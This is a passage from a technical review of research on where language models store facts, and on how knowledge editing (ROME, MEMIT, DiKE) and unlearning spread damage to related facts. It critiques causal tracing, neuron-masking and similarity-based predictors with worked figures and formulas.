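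In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to look for the neurons that express individual facts. The method raises a neuron's activation in small steps from zero to its actual level and scores the neuron by adding up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They called the highest-scoring neurons knowledge neurons. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) give the example that amplifying the knowledge neurons for "The capital of Ireland is" makes "Dublin" more likely. These neurons contribute to this answer, but they may also contribute to many others, and how selectively a model can forget the fact depends on how many.

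### Causal tracing on one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses causal tracing, which searches for facts by damaging a model's input and then repairing its activations one at a time. The paper's example is the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The probabilities below are invented.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally, and the researchers save its activations at every word and every layer. Seattle has a probability of 90%.
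2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" and leave the other words alone. The model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about, and Seattle falls to 10%.
3. They repeat the corrupted run, but replace the activation at one word and one layer with the saved one. If Seattle rises to 50%, that activation has restored half of the lost probability.
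4. They do this for every word and layer, and average the results over many facts.

The decisive activations included the outputs of middle MLP layers as the model processed the words of the subject. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers recall facts about the subject. They then changed the weights of one of these layers to replace individual facts, and took the success of these edits as support for their conclusion.

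However, tracing measures activations, while unlearning has to change weights. An activation at layer 15 can contain everything that layers 1 to 14 have computed about the Space Needle. Restoring it may therefore recover the answer "Seattle" even if the weights of layer 15 contributed little. Restoring only the output of one MLP layer narrows the search, but that output still depends on the layer's input from earlier layers.

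### Editing success as evidence of storage

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by also editing facts at other locations. To their surprise, they could change a fact by editing weights away from where existing methods located it. They could not use the tracing results to predict which layer would be best to edit.

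One possible reason is that an edit can work without removing anything. Suppose a model's existing weights add 4 to the score for Paris. If an editor changes another layer so that it adds 6 to the score for Rome, the model answers "Rome", although the original weights still add 4 to the score for Paris.

Wang and Veitch (2024), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, adapted techniques for aligning language models to find the best edit at any chosen location. In one example, edits at the proposed location worked well enough to seem like strong evidence that the localization was correct, but it had clearly failed. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a fact was stored at that location. By the same reasoning, Hase and colleagues' result does not prove that tracing identifies the wrong place, because the best place to override a fact may differ from the place where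 it is stored.

### How far memorized texts share neurons

Switching neurons off is a more direct test of whether a model depends on them. Chang and colleagues ran this test on texts that language models had memorized, such as poems, Bible verses, web addresses and postal addresses. For each text, they used a localization method to pick a small percentage of the neurons in each layer. They then switched those neurons off and measured how many words the model still predicted correctly in that text and in the other memorized texts.

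The most effective method, Hard Concrete, trains a mask over the neurons while the model's weights stay fixed. The mask must keep the model's predictions of the text accurate with as few neurons on as possible. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after switching off 0.5% of the neurons.

| Model | How the neurons were chosen | Target text | Other memorized texts |
|---|---|---|---|
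| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) | Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | Integrated gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 |
| Pythia (6.9 billion weights) | Hard Concrete | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Pythia (6.9 billion weights) | Integrated gradients | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Pythia (6.9 billion weights) | At random | −0.2 | −0.2 |

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset et al., 2026) cites this study as showing that memorized texts largely share the neurons attributed to them. The study's figures support a weaker claim. With Hard Concrete, the target text lost about twelve times as much accuracy as the others in GPT-2 XL and about four times as much in Pythia. This localization is much better than chance, but too imprecise to delete one text without harming the others.

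Precision also falls as more neurons are switched off. In the larger Pythia model, the target lost 29.2 points and the other texts lost 3.8 when 0.1% of the neurons were switched off. Raising the share to 0.5% lowered the target by another 28.5 points and the other texts by another 10.9. The neurons that the method ranked lower were evidently more widely shared.

The damage often fell on similar texts. Switching off the neurons for one postal address harmed other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible affected one another. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may use the same neurons for related texts, or that the method may fail to find the neurons specific to each. They also note that famous quotations from different works appear together on web pages, so some of this sharing may reflect overlap in the training data.

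Each text also depended on many layers. Switching off 0.1% of the neurons in 47 layers of GPT-2 XL, about 300 in total, usually did much more harm to recall of the target text than switching off 300 neurons in a single layer. The exception was the first layer in the comparison, but switching off neurons there also badly damaged recall of the other texts. These results concern word-for-word recall of long passages, and a fact that a model can express in many ways may be stored differently.

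### Unlearning at the attributed weights

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether localization helps remove facts. The researchers used 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors and made Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B forget a tenth of them. They ranked each model's value vectors with three localization methods, then unlearned by changing only the top 10%, or a random 10% for comparison.

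To trace a full trade-off curve for each method, researchers mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in varying proportions. At each point, they measured how much of an answer they had to supply before the model could complete the rest. The area under the curve is larger when a model forgets more of the target for the same loss elsewhere.

Randomly selected vectors scored highest in both models. In Llama they scored 0.529, while the three localization methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525. In OLMo they scored 0.582, against 0.508 to 0.542. Random selection also did better on a second measure, which compares how much the model has forgotten when it has lost 5% of its general usefulness. In three follow-up tests with Llama, one localization method, WAGLE, did slightly better than random selection on the first measure twice, but did worse on the second measure every time.

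To rule out the possibility that the methods had just picked the wrong vectors, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew where the knowledge was. They first trained each model on the authors to be kept, then taught it a second group, the remaining authors, by changing only a random 10% of the value vectors. Finally, they made the model unlearn the second group by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

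Knowing the location made no clear difference. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, the known vectors scored better in nine comparisons and the random ones in seven, and every p-value was above 0.3. The random vectors again did about as well as the known ones when the researchers stopped training with the model's final answers and instead trained Llama to match the layer-by-layer MLP outputs of a model that had never seen the forgotten authors. They concluded that effective unlearning does not require changing one particular set of weights.

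This conclusion applies to what the models output. When Lee and colleagues changed only the random vectors, the vectors that had learned facts about the authors stayed frozen, so changes elsewhere must have cancelled or blocked their contribution. This scores the same as removing the knowledge, but the facts might be easier to recover. In *LACUNA*, precise changes at a known site did make forgotten facts harder to recover. Lee and colleagues also caution that their artificial method of storing facts may not resemble ordinary training.

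### Several components supply one answer

A change in one place can make up for another partly because the contributions of different components add up. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how the model Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They calculated how much each component added directly to the score for "Italy".

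They found that four kinds of component contribute to the answer. Some attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, draw on the subject and promote words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" or "Rome". Others draw on the relation and promote many countries, regardless of the subject. A third group of heads does both. MLP layers at the last word of the prompt also promote countries in general, without favouring the right one.

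In an invented example, the subject might add 2 points each to Italy and Rome, while the relation adds 2 each to Italy, Spain and Egypt. Italy then has the highest total, 4, although neither source alone would have singled it out. A source can also promote a wrong answer. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a head that draws on the subject still promotes "basketball".

This division makes some components poor targets for unlearning. Weakening a head that promotes countries in general would affect questions about every monument, and a head that extracts the country from a subject does so for many subjects. The information specific to the Colosseum has to come from an earlier stage, where MLP layers add facts to the subject's representation.

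Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of facts and worked mainly with one model, although they found similar mechanisms in several others. Their preliminary results suggest that in larger models the relation heads depend more on the subject, so the division may be less clear there.

### The stage at which a fact is looked up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier tests of localization failed because they targeted the wrong stage. Methods such as causal tracing rate a component by its effect on the model's final answer. Guo and colleagues suspected that this favours components that extract a fact and put it into words. Changing those components would leave the fact in the model, which could still express it in another form. The paper instead proposes changing the MLP layers that look up the fact.

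They tested this on facts about which sport an athlete plays, using Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. At each layer they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the athlete's sport from the model's activations. The probes' accuracy rose steeply from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8, depending on the model, so the researchers treated the MLP layers in this range as the lookup stage.

In one experiment, researchers made the models forget that basketball players play basketball. The table shows how often the models still answered correctly, first when the question was in the format used for unlearning and then when it was multiple choice with four sports as options. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing.

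| Weights changed | Original format | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

After unlearning based on attribution patching, the models never gave the right answer in the original format but usually picked it from a list. Unlearning in the lookup layers worked in both formats. In a separate experiment, the researchers edited the models to associate 16 or 64 athletes with different sports, then retrained them on the true sports of half of those athletes. Up to 63% of the forgotten information about the other half returned when the researchers had used causal tracing to choose which weights to edit, but only about 20% returned when they had edited the lookup layers.

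These comparisons are strong evidence against using causal tracing or attribution patching to choose weights for unlearning. They are weaker evidence that localization helps at all, because changing the whole model did nearly as well as changing the lookup layers, and the relearning results for the lookup layers were fairly close to those for simpler baselines, such as random MLP layers. The multiple-choice score for the lookup layers is also hard to interpret. A model guessing at random would pick basketball about 25% of the time, so a score of 11% suggests that the model had partly learned to avoid the word.

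The evidence on why tracing fails is mixed. When Guo and colleagues limited each method to switching off about six million weights, causal tracing switched off 0.15% of the weights in the extraction MLP layers and 0.13% of those in the lookup layers, so it barely favored extraction. In Gemma-2-9B, causal tracing also selected some of the lookup layers. Meng and colleagues originally interpreted their traces as showing where a model recalls facts about a subject, so the two approaches differ less in some models than the labels suggest.

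The lookup stage is also very large, with 1.1 billion weights for a second collection of facts. The method separates looking up a fact from expressing it, but the model still looks up facts about all the athletes in the same layers. The unlearning procedure therefore has to find a change that affects the facts about some athletes and preserves the rest. In these experiments, additional training on the facts to be kept helped it do so.

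### Whether stronger models separate knowledge better

The amount of sharing may vary between models. In *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 20 open models using questions about 525 Wikipedia subjects, including people, places and events. For each subject, they ranked value vectors by how much their activations differed between questions about it and questions about five unrelated subjects. They then switched off the top 10% to 50% of the vectors in all but the first five layers.

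Their specialization score compares accuracy on the two kinds of question afterwards:

$$\text{score}=\frac{|A_{\text{unrelated}}-A_{\text{subject}}|}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

where $A_{\text{before}}$ is the model's accuracy before anything was switched off. If the vectors were equally important to everything, both accuracies would fall together and the score would be near zero.

Models that answered more questions correctly had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.92. In the Qwen1.5 family, the score rose from 0.019 for the model with 0.5 billion weights to 0.184 for the one with 14 billion. In OLMo 2 7B, it stayed near zero early in training and rose mainly later. Popular subjects also had higher scores than obscure ones. Hong and colleagues take this to mean that more capable models have less superposition of unrelated knowledge.

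Part of the correlation could be an artefact, because a model that answers more questions correctly can lose more. But this effect is probably small. If a model that has lost a subject picks at random among four answers, the highest possible score is about 0.59 for the smallest Qwen model and 0.70 for the largest, a difference far too small to explain a tenfold rise.

Even so, a score of 0.184 is much lower than separate storage would produce. It means that after the largest Qwen model lost a tenth to a half of the vectors in the affected layers, its accuracy on the two kinds of question differed, on average, by only 18% of its original accuracy. The researchers also used the same questions to choose the vectors and measure the damage, which probably makes the vectors look more specialized than they are.

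More importantly for unlearning, the comparison subjects had no overlap with the target. Vectors that distinguish Barack Obama from a randomly chosen battle may still be used for many other American politicians, so the study provides little evidence about closely related knowledge.

The researchers also tested whether specialization improves a model's use of knowledge, by training Llama 2 7B further on ten popular subjects. Its accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.67 when they updated only the most active vectors and to 0.63 when they updated all of them, but fell to 0.58 when they updated a random selection. The choice of weights seemed to matter more here than in Lee and colleagues' unlearning experiments. But the reported variation around these averages was as large as 0.3, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

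### Checking an attribution without knowing the answer

Ordinary training leaves no record of which weights hold a given fact. Researchers can compare one attribution method with another, but two methods may agree because they make the same mistake, such as selecting neurons that respond to any question about capitals. Boglioni and colleagues call it circular to treat one method's output as the true location and grade another method against it.

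Experiments on the model do not settle the question either. Switching neurons off can show that the model needs them to recall a fact, but it also needs neurons that process grammar. Testing other facts as well reveals some of the sharing, but only among the facts tested. If the model loses related facts together, the facts may share storage or the method may be imprecise. Chang and colleagues faced this ambiguity with postal addresses.

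In a second test, Chang and colleagues used facts whose locations in the model they knew. They took 156 sentences about people and things that had become prominent in 2021, after the models' training data ended. They taught each sentence to a fresh copy of the model by changing only a random 0.1% or 1% of its value vectors, then checked whether each localization method could find those vectors.

All five methods did far better than chance. When the researchers had changed 0.1% of the vectors, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the changed vectors in three of the four models while selecting 0.5% of the neurons in each layer. It ranked about the same against the other methods as it had in the experiments with naturally memorized texts.

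This result is hard to extend to ordinary knowledge. The methods recovered more of the changed vectors when the researchers had confined a sentence to fewer vectors, possibly because the information was then more concentrated. Ordinary training does not limit which vectors can change, so a method that finds one sentence in a thousandth of a model's value vectors may miss much of a fact learned this way. Nobody can measure how much it missed without a record of where the fact is stored.

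## Editing experiments: which other facts change when one is edited

Researchers can study how facts affect one another without knowing where a model stores them, by changing one fact in a trained model and checking which other answers change. Knowledge editing, which replaces a model's answer with a new one, suits this purpose because its best-known methods calculate the weight change from a formula. Researchers can use the formula to predict how strongly an edit will disturb any other fact, then test the prediction.

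### The formula for a single edit

Meng and colleagues designed the editing method ROME for the layers that causal tracing had identified. It treats $W$, the second matrix of one MLP layer, as an associative memory. An editor might use ROME to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

1. ROME finds the key, $k_*$. It puts short random openings in front of "Space Needle", runs the model on each text, and averages the activations that reach $W$ at the last token of the name. (A token is a word or piece of a word that the model processes as one unit.)
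2. It finds the new value, $v_*$, by searching for a layer output that makes "Paris" the likely answer. A second term in the loss discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. It replaces $W$ with the matrix that returns exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$ and fits the associations already in the layer as closely as possible.

The result is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,k_*^\top C^{-1}}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

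where $C$ is the sum of the outer products of the stored keys with themselves. Nobody has a list of those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text.

Now let the layer receive the key of another fact, $k_j$. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, write the change in its output as

$$\hat Wk_j-Wk_j = p(k_*,k_j)\,(v_*-Wk_*),\qquad p(k_*,k_j)=\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_j}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

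The bracket is the change that the editor wanted for the Space Needle. The edit also disturbs the other fact by adding a fraction $p$ of that change to it, which is none of it at $p=0$ and all of it at $p=1$.

As in the gradient-overlap rule, the disturbance is proportional to the overlap between keys, but here $C^{-1}$ discounts directions that many keys share. For example, suppose a layer stores two facts with the keys (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.8 because they share a large first component. Dividing each component by its typical size, which is called whitening, turns the keys into (1, 1) and (1, −1). These are orthogonal, so $p=0$ and editing one fact does not change the other. Whitening is one reason the large raw overlaps that Kaplan and colleagues found between place names need not cause equally large interference.

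Single edits do fairly little damage to facts about other subjects. Meng and colleagues tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on subjects that shared the edited fact's original answer, such as other landmarks in Seattle. The model preferred the right answer to the newly written one in 83.0% of cases before editing, 78.9% after a ROME edit, and 10.3% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer.

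### Writing many facts

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, adds to each edited layer

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, the columns of $R$ are the changes wanted for them, and $C_0$ is the average outer product of old keys multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, typically 15,000. Raising $\lambda$ protects the old associations better but writes the new ones less completely. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two solutions to one problem of preserving old associations while memorizing new ones. ROME insists on the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT accepts some error. In MEMIT, the disturbance to another fact is $\Delta k_j$, a weighted sum of all the changes in the batch.

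MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers, six in GPT-J. When the researchers wrote 10,000 facts into that model, it gave the new answer to 96.7% of the questions, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. Writing the same facts one after another with ROME reduced accuracy on the unrelated facts to 0.9%. But the unrelated facts were a random sample, and Meng and colleagues had warned in the ROME paper that such a sample is likely to miss damage, because edits are most likely to damage facts about neighbouring subjects.

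### How disturbances build up

Hu and colleagues extended the ROME formula to a sequence of edits. After $n$ of them, the output for an original fact $j$ has moved by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i,k_j)\,\delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change wanted in edit $i$. They call this sum the interference term. Edited facts suffer it too, but only from the edits that come after them, so the earliest edits are the most exposed.

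The term grows more slowly if the disturbances partly cancel, as in Kaplan and colleagues' analysis of fine-tuning. Suppose 1,000 edits are all the same size, and each shifts another fact by 2% of that size. The other fact moves by 20 times the size of a single edit if all the shifts point the same way, but by about 0.6 times that size if they are unrelated. Hu and colleagues write that interference accumulates linearly, which describes the first case better than the second.

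The researchers measured $p$, the overlap between whitened keys, for 128 facts in 11 models with up to 13 billion weights. Most values were close to zero, but a few were very large. The values were more concentrated around zero in larger models, which they interpret as larger models storing facts with less superposition. In the raw activations of two Llama models, they saw no tendency towards right angles.

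The method itself produces some of this pattern. Whitening spreads a collection of vectors evenly over the available dimensions, so two vectors drawn from it at random typically overlap by only about $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, which is higher in larger models. The researchers whitened with statistics from general text, not from the 128 facts, so whitening does not explain the whole pattern. Still, angles near 90 degrees are weak evidence that training pushed the facts apart.

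The largest overlaps may also come from shared final tokens rather than related knowledge. In GPT-J's first layer, seven pairs of facts had $p=1.00$, and the next highest value was 0.13. The seven included the Russian writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, but also Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1, products of rival companies. GPT-J's attention and MLP layers work in parallel, so its first MLP layer receives only the current token. Names that end in the same token therefore have identical keys in that layer, whatever they refer to. Editing methods normally use later layers, where the keys contain more information about the whole name.

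To show the effect on answers, Hu and colleagues edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME. The model's confidence in unrelated facts fell until it forgot them. They conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails. The algebra is exact for the output of a single edited layer, but they did not check whether the facts with the largest calculated interference were forgotten first.

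The size of each change matters as well as the overlap. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that MEMIT withstands single destabilizing edits better than ROME. When facts in GPT-J were edited one at a time, MEMIT also lost about a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME did, but its score on neighbouring facts still declined continuously.

### Predicting the damage before an edit

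An engineer would like to know which facts are at risk before changing any weights. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed GradSim, the cosine similarity between the gradients of two facts:

$$\text{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\big)$$

Here $q$ is a question, $a$ is its answer, and $\theta$ is all the model's weights. The score is high when the same small change to the weights would make both answers more likely. Since the score is a cosine, it does not depend on the length of the gradients, so it does not measure the size of the effect.

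Qin and colleagues tested GradSim with ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and a Llama 2 model. They mostly studied facts that ought to change with the edit. For instance, after an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the model should also answer that he speaks Arabic. For these facts, GradSim had a correlation of up to 0.85 with the increase in the correct new answer's likelihood. There was no significant correlation for facts that the edit should have left unchanged. The researchers interpreted this as confirming that GradSim is specific to ripple effects, but it is a negative result for predicting collateral damage.

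Their failure cases are still informative about entanglement, because the new answer spread to related questions without regard to logic. After the DiCaprio edit, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original statement and its negation had very similar gradients. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks.

*CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) compares facts by their activations instead of their gradients. Its score, CLaRE, is the cosine similarity between two facts' hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Each state is taken at the last token of the subject, in the last of the layers that causal tracing identifies as important for recall. This requires only a partial forward pass for each prompt and produces one vector per fact, instead of a gradient as large as the model.

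The researchers compared the two scores on 1,000 pairs of facts per model, each made up of a fact to edit and a control fact that should stay the same. They applied five editing methods to three models and measured both how far the control fact's scores for all possible next tokens moved and the absolute change in the log-probability of its original answer. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the five methods.

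| Model | Measure of change | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | All token scores | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-2 XL | Original answer | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-J | All token scores | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Original answer | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | All token scores | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original answer | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |

CLaRE did best in every comparison, but the absolute figures probably overstate how well it would predict damage to an arbitrary fact. Baser and colleagues first made trial edits with AlphaEdit, one of the five methods, and then chose pairs of facts with a wide range of resulting changes. Most pairs in their collection of 11,427 facts have a similarity between 0.2 and 0.6, and they saw hardly any change below about 0.7. Most pairs in a random sample would therefore show similarly little change, which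 usually lowers a correlation.

The reported correlations are also not entirely consistent. For Llama 3 and AlphaEdit, the main comparison gives 0.88, but a later layer-by-layer analysis of the same pairs gives 0.65 at the layer that CLaRE uses. The paper does not explain the difference.

A change in output does not necessarily mean that the model has lost a fact. If every token score rises by the same amount, the first measure registers a large change even though the probabilities stay the same. The second measure counts an improvement in the right answer as much as a decline. A useful test for unlearning would count how many right answers became wrong.

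An edit can also do little damage to a fact that has high similarity to the edited one. After the researchers changed Denmark's capital to London in GPT-2 XL, the log-probability of Stockholm as Sweden's capital changed by only 0.07, even though the two facts had a CLaRE score of 0.88. But they also give a change of 2.12 as an example of a minimal effect, and that is about an eightfold change in probability if the logs are natural, as is usual.

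Baser and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, but a mechanism is plausible. The editing methods write to layers at or just before the one where CLaRE compares hidden states, and similar hidden states tend to go with similar keys, whereas GradSim also counts gradients in the many layers that the edits never touch. This would explain CLaRE's advantage, but the advantage may then not carry over to methods that change the whole model. The comparison did not include the whitened key overlap $p$, which is the natural predictor given the editing formula.

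### Damage across a large network of facts

In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built FACTPROP, a graph of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities, checked against the database Wikidata. Two facts are linked if they share an entity. For each update, they taught a model a false answer, such as Lyon for the capital of France, then counted its wrong answers about facts one to five links away that it had previously answered correctly.

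The researchers made these updates with LoRA rather than closed-form edits. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, which here were in the attention layers. Each update used 150 questions about the false fact, mixed with 500 other questions meant to protect the rest of the model's knowledge.

Across about 139,000 tests, 36% of the right answers turned wrong. The share was 38% for Qwen3.5-2B, 52% for Qwen3.5-9B, 34% for Qwen3.6-27B and 21% for Gemma-4-31B, so it did not rise or fall steadily with size. In a separate set of 30 updates to Qwen3.5-9B, the damage was much greater, and it declined only slowly with distance:

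| Links from the updated fact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers that turned wrong | 93.9% | 79.6% | 79.2% | 76.3% | 74.6% |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as errors propagating through connected knowledge. But losing three quarters of the answers five links away could equally mean that the update damaged the model's factual recall in general. They included 50 unrelated questions as a control to rule this out, but they don't report the scores in the text of the paper. Some of the errors may also be changes in wording, because an answer had to match an accepted name exactly.

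In all four models, facts with popular answers turned wrong more often than facts with rare ones, whether the updated fact was itself popular or rare. The researchers define popularity as the number of facts in the graph that have the same answer, so the location of an obscure town in the United States counts as popular knowledge. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models hold well-known facts less firmly. It could also partly reflect the type of relation, since countries are the answers to many questions, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not separate this from popularity.

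They also report that updates to popular facts spread more errors, but the evidence for this is weaker. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3.5-9B and noisier in the other models. Even in Qwen3.5-9B, the set of 30 updates showed the reverse: updates to rare facts turned 85.1% of answers wrong on average, compared with 80.5% for popular ones. Each figure comes from only ten updates.

The similarity between two entities' names explained very little about which answers turned wrong. The correlation was 0.05, and almost exactly zero among facts at the same distance from the same update. Pairs with nearly identical names failed more often, at 64%, but they made up less than 1% of all pairs. These results rule out confusion between similar spellings as the main cause, but not similar representations, because entities with quite different names can have similar hidden states.

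The researchers then tried to limit the damage by penalizing changes in the model's answers to 100 popular facts from elsewhere in the graph during the update. This reduced the average share of errors in Qwen3.5-9B from 79.8% to 68.0%. Protecting 100 rare facts instead reduced it to 71.6%, and protecting 100 randomly chosen facts reduced it to 74.7%. Popularity alone does not explain why protecting rare facts worked better than protecting random ones.

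### Facts about the same subject

ROME's key represents the subject and not the relation. These transformers process text from left to right, so the key at the end of "France" is the same whether the words that follow are about the capital or the currency. In the editing formula, this means $p=1$. The edit changes every other fact about France by the full amount, and whitening cannot prevent this because no rescaling separates two identical keys. If the relation comes first, as in "the capital of France", the keys can differ, but ROME does not use that difference.

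The other facts survive only if the new value still contains the information they depend on. ROME does little to protect them, since it preserves only the model's continuation of a phrase such as "France is a". For example, after Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. It wrongly placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy both before and after the edit.

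Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, measured this damage with a new collection of edits, each paired with facts about the same subject that do not depend on the edited fact. For example, an edit that changes the president of the United States should not change its capital. The table shows how often the models still answered questions about these other facts correctly. AlphaEdit restricts each edit to directions in which the keys of a general sample of facts have almost no component.

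| Editing method | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 80.9% |
| ROME | 50.3% | 53.0% |
| MEMIT | 59.7% | 61.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| DiKE | 71.3% | 70.6% |

DiKE is the researchers' own method. It trains a small network to split a subject's hidden state into a part that concerns the relation being edited and a part that does not. It then changes the first part and penalizes changes to the second. Because the facts share a key, DiKE has to separate them in the layer's output instead. DiKE works better than the other methods, but Llama 3 still loses about 10 percentage points and GPT-J about 16.

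Making several edits to one subject is harder still. If two edits in a MEMIT batch have the same key but require different outputs, the least-squares solution can at best produce their average. When Zhang and colleagues made up to eight edits to the same subject at once, ROME's performance fell sharply, while DiKE still wrote nearly all the new answers in most cases. DiKE also preserved more of the subject's unedited facts than the other methods did.

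### From writing an answer to removing one

An editor could also use the ROME formula to make a model forget, by choosing a value $v_*$ that favours no particular city for the Space Needle. The key and the overlap $p$ with every other fact would stay the same, and only the change in the layer's output, $v_*-Wk_*$, would differ. Editing experiments can therefore show which facts a weight change at a given site is likely to affect, but they are a poorer guide to how forgetting would change those facts. Writing "Paris" may make the model more likely to place neighbouring landmarks in Paris, whereas removing "Seattle" may just make it less certain where they are.

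Unlike gradient ascent, the formula also has a natural stopping point. The edit is complete once the layer returns $v_*$, and the disturbance to every other fact is a fixed fraction of a finite change.

Editing tests also differ from unlearning in the facts they use. Most edit facts about unrelated subjects, and the disturbances from those edits are likely to cancel each other more than those from removing a forget set on a single topic. The experiments with up to eight edits to the same subject are closer to unlearning, but a forget set can contain thousands of facts.

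The matrix $C$ serves as a retain set, but it describes only the average use of the layer. It protects directions common in general text, with no special protection for the few facts closest to the target. An engineer who wants to remove one area of chemistry and keep the rest would need to add the neighbouring facts explicitly. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar by giving ROME extra facts about the edited subject to preserve. In Llama 3, this raised accuracy on the subject's other facts from 53.0% to 62.3%, still well below the original 80.9%.

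Editing and forgetting also have different standards of success. Meng and colleagues' main test counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. An edit from Seattle to Paris passes if the model then gives Paris a probability of 60% and Seattle 30%. But the model would still answer Seattle in about three of every ten sampled responses, so the edit would have failed to remove the original answer.

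## Unlearning trained models: how far the damage spreads and what survives

Unlearning usually changes all of a model's weights in many small steps, whereas an edit changes chosen layers by a calculated amount. No formula gives the total effect of unlearning on other facts, so researchers have to make a model unlearn something, test it on other material and look for a pattern in what it has lost.

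### Damage at increasing distance from the target

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) compared the damage from 100 forget sets. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics by similarity of meaning and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They unlearned each set from a fresh copy of the model, then tested that copy on the forget set, on other passages from the same topic and on passages from the other nine topics. They did this with two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and three unlearning algorithms.

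Their main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th of the passage's $T$ tokens. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If perplexity rises fivefold, the typical probability of the correct next token falls to a fifth, for example from 30% to 6%.

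The table shows the results for Llama under plain gradient ascent. The last two columns come from a separate multiple-choice test about the passages.

| Tested material | Rise in perplexity | Accuracy before | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 times | 61.4% | 9.3 points |
| Same topic | 3.80 times | 57.9% | 3.6 points |
| Other topics | 2.42 times | 59.0% | 2.9 points |

The damage declines with distance on both measures, but not equally steeply. On a logarithmic scale, perplexity on the other topics rose a little over half as much as on the forget set. In the question test, the other topics lost about a third as much as the forget set, and almost as much as the rest of the target's own topic. The gap between those last two was only 0.7 points, so topic may hardly have mattered once a passage was outside the forget set.

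The question test also shows that the model had forgotten little. It still answered 52.1% of the questions about the forget set, even though its perplexity there had risen fivefold. One possible reason is that every passage was encyclopedia prose. Gradient ascent may have made the model assign a lower probability to that style, which would raise perplexity on all topics without removing many facts.

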